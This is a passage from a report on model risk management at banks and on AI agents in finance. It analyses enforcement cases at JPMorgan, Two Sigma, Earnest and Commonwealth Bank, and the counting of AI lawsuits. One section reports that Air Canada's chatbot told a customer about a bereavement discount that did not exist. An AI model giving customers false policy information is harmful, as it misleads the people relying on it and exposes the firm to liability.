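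Other reports also suggest that firms are at an early stage of adopting agents. Armand Angeli, an AI specialist at the French network of finance directors, said that there are very few true uses of agents, according to Global Finance's *AI In Finance*. American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI* cites a Capgemini executive who said, based on a company report, that fewer than about 10 per cent of firms had put critical work into production with AI. That figure is about a year old, which is a long time in this field, and Capgemini sells help with such projects. In May 2026, DBS was still trialling agents for teams and for complex work across the bank, according to an interview with its chief executive cited in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026).

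The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from around the world, found that firms already use agents to detect fraud, according to GMA News' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. These agents might only collect records for an analyst, or they might freeze customers' accounts by themselves, which would require much stronger controls. In the British regulators' survey, hardly any firms had agents that acted with little human involvement.

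A bank could make its claims easier to judge by publishing what its agents may do without approval, how many such actions they take, and how many it later has to reverse. Until some banks do so, outsiders have little evidence of how well controls like SAFR work on large numbers of real payments.

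## Failures, complaints and enforcement cases

In the best-documented failures at financial firms, an existing control would usually have prevented the harm or ended it sooner. Employees knew about a weakness, or a written policy covered it, but nobody acted. Other failures came from parts of a system that ordinary validation seldom tests, such as a rule that rejects applicants before the credit model scores them. A few harms fall outside model risk management.

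The table covers four firms. None of their failures is known to have come from a language model's wrong answer or an AI agent's wrong action, so they are better evidence about model risk management than about generative AI. The entries for Earnest, a student lender, are a state attorney general's allegations, which the company denies.

| Case | Control in place | Control missing | Would ordinary MRM have been enough? |
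|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan: a trading model understated risk | Review before approval | Thorough back-testing | Yes, for the model's errors |
| Two Sigma: an employee changed live models | Staff had identified the weakness | Restricted access and a log of changes | Yes |
| Earnest: staff overruled the credit model | A written approval rule | Enforcement of the rule, records of overrides | Yes |
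| Earnest: automatic refusals, inaccurate reasons | A menu of standard reasons | Tests of the rules and letters around the model | Only if it covered the whole lending process |
| Earnest: scores based on a college's default rate | A fair-lending policy | Tests for discrimination | No |
| Commonwealth Bank: job cuts after a voice bot's launch | Not published | A check of expected calls against actual ones | Probably not |

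### Controls that nobody applied

JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses of 2012 involved an ordinary statistical model. That January, the bank adopted a new value-at-risk model for a portfolio run from London. Value at risk is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 20. The new model roughly halved the portfolio's estimated value at risk. The bank's inquiry found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct formula gives a change of 9.5 per cent and the faulty one 4.8 per cent.

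JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on the portfolio. The Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance already called for the checks that would have exposed the error, but the bank's reviewers did little back-testing and approved the model despite its known weaknesses. A correct estimate might not have prevented the loss, because the trading unit also broke other risk limits hundreds of times in early 2012 and nobody made it cut its positions.

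In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment advisers, announced that Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, would pay $90 million in penalties (SEC, 2025). Employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but the firm failed to address them reasonably. Modellers could change certain settings of a live model without approval.

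In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC accuses Jian Wu, a model developer at Two Sigma, of secretly changing at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, when the changes had made them effectively copy other Two Sigma models. According to the complaint, the changes earned Wu millions of dollars in incentive pay and cost some clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Wu also faces criminal charges.

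Copied forecasts are dangerous even when the original is good. Suppose a firm gives ten models equal weight, and four of them secretly copy a fifth. Half of the firm's money then depends on one forecast, although the inventory still lists ten models.

Ordinary MRM would have been enough here. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change, but the guidance didn't apply to Two Sigma, which isn't a bank. A daily comparison of the models' forecasts could also have revealed the copying, even if nobody knew about the changed settings. The employees who spotted the vulnerability had the competence needed for effective challenge but evidently lacked the influence it also requires. More than two and a half years passed between their discovery and the first alleged change.

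A bank that lets any developer edit a live chatbot's instructions without approval or a log entry has the same weakness.

The Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan lender Earnest on 10 July 2025, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). According to the settlement itself, the Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, the settlement alleges, underwriters could overrule the model on both approvals and interest rates until 2018.

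Earnest's underwriters did not have to record why they overrode the model. The company gave them a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. An underwriter could, for example, offer someone with a job at a top law firm a better rate than the model's score justified. The validators of the scorecard CC-014 required staff to record their reasons for overriding a score, and the same requirement at Earnest would have shown how often underwriters overrode the model.

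Another Earnest policy required the company's compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending policy. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that the officer never received any. If so, an internal auditor could have discovered the failure by asking to see one certificate.

Failures caused by neglecting known controls are probably overrepresented in these cases. A regulator can prove fairly easily that a firm ignored its own policy or a weakness its staff had reported. It is much harder to prove that a firm should have foreseen a new kind of failure, so fewer such cases are likely to end in a settlement.

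### The parts around the model

Earnest made lending decisions in three stages, and its main risk score came last. Before that, "knockout rules" automatically declined some applicants. Until June 2023, one rule declined anyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident (green card holder), before they could submit a full application and without considering whether they could repay.

Validators who tested only the score would have missed this, because their data would have included none of the applicants the rule rejected. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 60 of them lack a green card. The rule rejects those 60 before they are scored. If the score is fair to the other 940, a test of it finds nothing wrong.

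A fixed rule like this is not a model under SR 26-2, the American agencies' 2026 guidance, but the settlement covers it. Earnest has to drop the rule if it still uses it, list all its knockout rules with their thresholds and dates of use, test them every year for compliance with fair-lending law, and make someone responsible for this work. A bank could cover such rules too by validating the whole path from application to decision.

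Earnest's letters explaining refusals had a similar problem. American law requires lenders to give declined applicants specific reasons. Earnest's employees chose these from a drop-down menu that sometimes left out reasons the model had used, such as the applicant's type of degree. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest then introduced software to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce one. When that happened, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application, but couldn't see how it had reached its decision.

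A validator could confirm that the model predicts defaults accurately and still miss every letter that gives a false reason. A better test would take 200 declined applications, find which inputs lowered each score most, and compare them with the reasons in the letters. The settlement requires Earnest to have methods for checking each reason in every letter and for ensuring that it uses interpretable models for lending decisions. The second requirement makes sense because explanation methods performed badly in the experiments with correlated inputs.

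Earnest also allegedly designed one student loan model, at least in part, to reproduce decisions made in its refinancing business. If validators measure such a model's accuracy by its agreement with past decisions, it can score well by copying the underwriters' prejudices. For accepted applicants, CC-014's developers avoided this problem by predicting whether customers repaid rather than whether staff had approved them.

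Client-facing assistants also need to be tested against the policies they describe, as a case from outside finance shows. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death, and it answered that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" when Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

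PYMNTS treats the answer as something AI invented, but the tribunal didn't establish how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it in November 2022, before language model chatbots were common, so it may have followed a badly written script. Either way, the customer and the airline would have suffered the same harm. A bank can guard against both causes by comparing its chatbot's answers about fees and refunds with the policy its staff apply. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and concerned less than C$1,000, so it doesn't settle how courts elsewhere would treat a bank, but a bank would be unwise to rely on the airline's argument.

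### Harms that validators don't look for

Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average loan default rate at the college an applicant had attended. Suppose two applicants have the same income and credit history, but 3 per cent of borrowers from one applicant's college default and 15 per cent from the other's. The second applicant gets a lower score and a higher interest rate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest failed to test its models for such effects.

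Ordinary validators could well have approved the variable, because a college's default rate may predict whether a borrower will default, and none of the three usual elements of validation tests for unfairness.

Fair-lending specialists have a test for this, in which the lender rebuilds the model without the variable and compares the two versions. Suppose the model's Gini coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.49, while the gap in approval rates between white and Black applicants narrows from 8 percentage points to 4. The lender would find it hard to justify keeping the variable for such a small gain in accuracy. The settlement doesn't give the real figures for Earnest, or the number of people who got worse terms.

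The Attorney General's remedy added the missing fairness test to MRM. Earnest must adopt an MRM policy, keep an inventory of its lending models, test them for fairness at least once a year, and test again after certain events, including a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. These are familiar MRM controls extended to cover fairness. The annual test is stricter than SR 26-2, which sets no frequency for validation.

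Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how many customer service staff it needed after introducing an AI voice bot. The bot, which finds out what callers want and passes them to a specialist where necessary, went live in June 2025, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. It said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, but then had to concede that calls had risen, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

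Both statements could be true. Suppose staff normally answer 50,000 calls a week and customers start making 5,000 more. If the bot handles 2,000, staff still answer 53,000. The bot has saved work, but the bank needs more people than before. A bank could measure the saving properly by sending a random half of its calls through the bot and comparing the two halves.

The claimed saving of 2,000 calls a week also looks too small for 45 jobs. It comes to about nine calls per employee per working day. If an employee can take 30 calls a day, about 13 employees could handle those calls. This is only a rough check, because the bank hasn't published its calculation and some of the calls may have been long.

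The Finance Sector Union took Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) to the country's workplace tribunal over its refusal to disclose call volumes. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says that the bank was offering overtime and had team leaders answering calls, and that management admitted failing to consider properly that the increase in calls would last for months. The union has an obvious interest in this version, but the bank also conceded an error. It told Information Age, in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised, let the employees keep their jobs, and began reviewing its internal processes.

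Validators of the voice bot would normally test whether it understands callers and sends them to the right team, but it could pass every test and the job cuts would still be a mistake. The staffing estimate might itself count as a model because it is a number used in a decision, and comparing it with a few weeks of actual calls would have revealed the problem. But many banks would treat it as a business plan and never enter it in the model inventory.

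Contract terms can also affect which harms a bank measures. Large American banks are changing their terms to make customers fully liable when an AI assistant transfers money wrongly, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). The change is not itself an incident, and it doesn't show that such transfers are common. A customer's own assistant falls outside the bank's MRM, but if the assistant belongs to the bank, the terms create a bad incentive. A wrong transfer of $5,000 would cost the customer the full amount but might cost the bank nothing, so a bank that ranks its AI systems by its own expected losses could put a harmful assistant in the lowest risk tier.

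Banks may face a similar problem with their own suppliers and insurers. American Banker's opinion piece on the 2026 guidance says that vendors' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, and that since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. A bank that pays $600,000 a year for a language model and loses $5 million because of a fault in it would recover at most $600,000 under such a contract. This gives the bank a good reason to test the model itself, provided the loss falls on the bank.

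### Counting lawsuits

The number of AI lawsuits has risen quickly, but it is weak evidence of how well banks control AI. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counted 15 AI-related shareholder suits in American federal courts in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025. In these suits, investors typically claim that a company misled them before its share price fell.

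Only three of the 15 concerned the use of AI, and one of those also concerned its development. The rest were about AI developers, data centres and hardware. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of suits solely about the use of AI stayed between one and four a year, while the number of all AI suits rose from 5 to 16. The fall in market value is an even less informative measure. Two suits account for more than 90 per cent of the fall that Cornerstone Research links to AI suits in 2026, so that figure mostly reflects the size of two companies.

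American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent from 2021 to 2025, according to the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that figure and a total of more than 700 lawsuits since 2020. American Banker's opinion piece cites the percentage as a reason for banks to worry about gaps in their insurance.

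The percentage is large partly because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. A rise from 28 suits to 302 would produce it. The count covers all industries, and a filing shows only that someone has sued. A copyright claim against an AI developer, for example, is not evidence of whether a bank's loan chatbot quotes the right fee.

Hill and Pocock produced the figure in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which provides AI liability insurance, The Royal Gazette reported. Testudo benefits if companies believe their existing insurance is inadequate, though that doesn't make the count wrong. Another of the broker's reports, *Gallagher Re* (2026), gives a very different figure of more than 200 active cases involving AI or machine learning. The two figures don't contradict each other, since active cases are only some of all the cases ever filed,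 but anyone who quotes either figure should say what it counts.

### What incident records leave out

Even a complete list of AI failures at banks would not give a failure rate without a count of how often the banks used AI. If one bank receives 12 complaints about its chatbot from 6 million conversations and another receives three from 100,000, the second bank has 15 times as many complaints per conversation. Outsiders usually see only the complaints, so a large bank that uses AI widely will tend to look worse than a small one that uses it badly.

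Published cases also leave out near misses, such as a fraudulent payment that a treasurer stops in time. They therefore overrepresent controls that failed, and can make human review or guardrails look less useful than they are.

They can also make a missing control look more important than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 lenders never test their models for discrimination, and two of those 40 end up in enforcement cases. This doesn't show that testing would have prevented the cases. The other 38 also skipped the tests without facing a case, and if enforcement hit two of the 100 lenders at random, there would be about a one in six chance that neither had tested. One settlement can't show how much testing reduces harm, so the argument for testing at Earnest has to be based on how the test works.

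Cases also take years to become public. Earnest stopped using the college default rate nearly eight years before its settlement, and Wu's alleged changes began more than three years before Two Sigma settled. Even if the AI agents that banks are introducing now failed often, few of those failures would have reached a settlement yet.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on the American system through which pilots and other aviation staff confidentially report safety problems, including near misses. Such a database could show banks which controls fail and how, well before an enforcement case does. Voluntary reports would still not provide a failure rate, because some firms would report more diligently than others. Estimating one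 would also require the number of conversations, payments or loan decisions that each firm's AI had handled.
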